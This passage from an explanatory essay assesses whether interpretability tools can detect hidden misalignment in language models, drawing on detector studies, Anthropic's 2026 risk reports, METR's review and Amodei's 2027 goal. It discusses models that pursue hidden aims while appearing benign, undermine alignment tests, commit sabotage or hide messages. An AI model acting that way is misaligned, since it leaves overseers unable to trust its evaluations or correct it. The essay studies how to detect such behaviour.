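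In 2025 David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose tested many such detectors on "quirky" language models, which are trained to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that the technique might be useful when the stakes are low but needed to improve before being relied on in high-stakes settings. A detector may also flag an honest request because its subject is unfamiliar, and it will treat bad behaviour as normal if that behaviour was already present in the trusted set.

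### Internal evidence in risk reports

AI developers now publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and some of these include evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was using heavily for its own work. The report considers whether a model might pursue a hidden aim but do nothing suspicious for months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for earlier models, mainly because they seemed unable to hide such an aim so reliably. The company adds that it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models.

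Other reports also use interpretability as supporting evidence. One from Anthropic lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" among the evidence that a model could not have undermined the tests of its alignment, along with evaluations of its ability to commit sabotage and hide messages. Another discusses such investigations in about a page. This is a sensible use of partial coverage, because a sign of concealment would have been important and finding none is mildly reassuring.

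Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much broader claim: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." This is a claim of absence, stated as a probability. Four weaker claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, the details of the training process, and an assessment of the models themselves. None of these requires a complete account of the network. Together they can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they would fail for different reasons. A model that hid its aims well might make both the assessment and the comparison with earlier models unreliable.

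Anthropic treats misalignment differently when it appears only in certain contexts. It argues that the expected harm is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. That caution is appropriate because rare triggers are hard to find. A commentary on the document points out that the overall rating for this threat rose from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

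In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

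Another way to bound the risk from unexplained computation is to argue that the model's capabilities are limited. If a model couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters less whether some unexplained mechanism would start one. Unlike a proof about the network, this argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined something like a medical scan to check a model for faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power. His forecast was less ambitious. He bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but worried that AI might advance too quickly to allow that much time.

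With 2027 a few weeks away, the published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the goal. Its researchers have made progress, including the workspace directions that exposed a planted aim on unrelated questions. But in AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals gave little or no help on the harder models. Anthropic also described its interpretability work in April as "limited," which suggests that the scan Amodei imagined was not yet the main basis for its safety decisions.

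It will be difficult to tell when the goal has been met, because nobody can calculate the share of problems detected in a real model without knowing how many it has. Researchers can plant problems and count how many a method finds, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose a dangerous mechanism seemed 10% likely before a search, and a method that detects 90% of natural problems found nothing. There would still be a 1.1% chance that the mechanism exists. Whether that is low enough depends on what the model could do with the mechanism.
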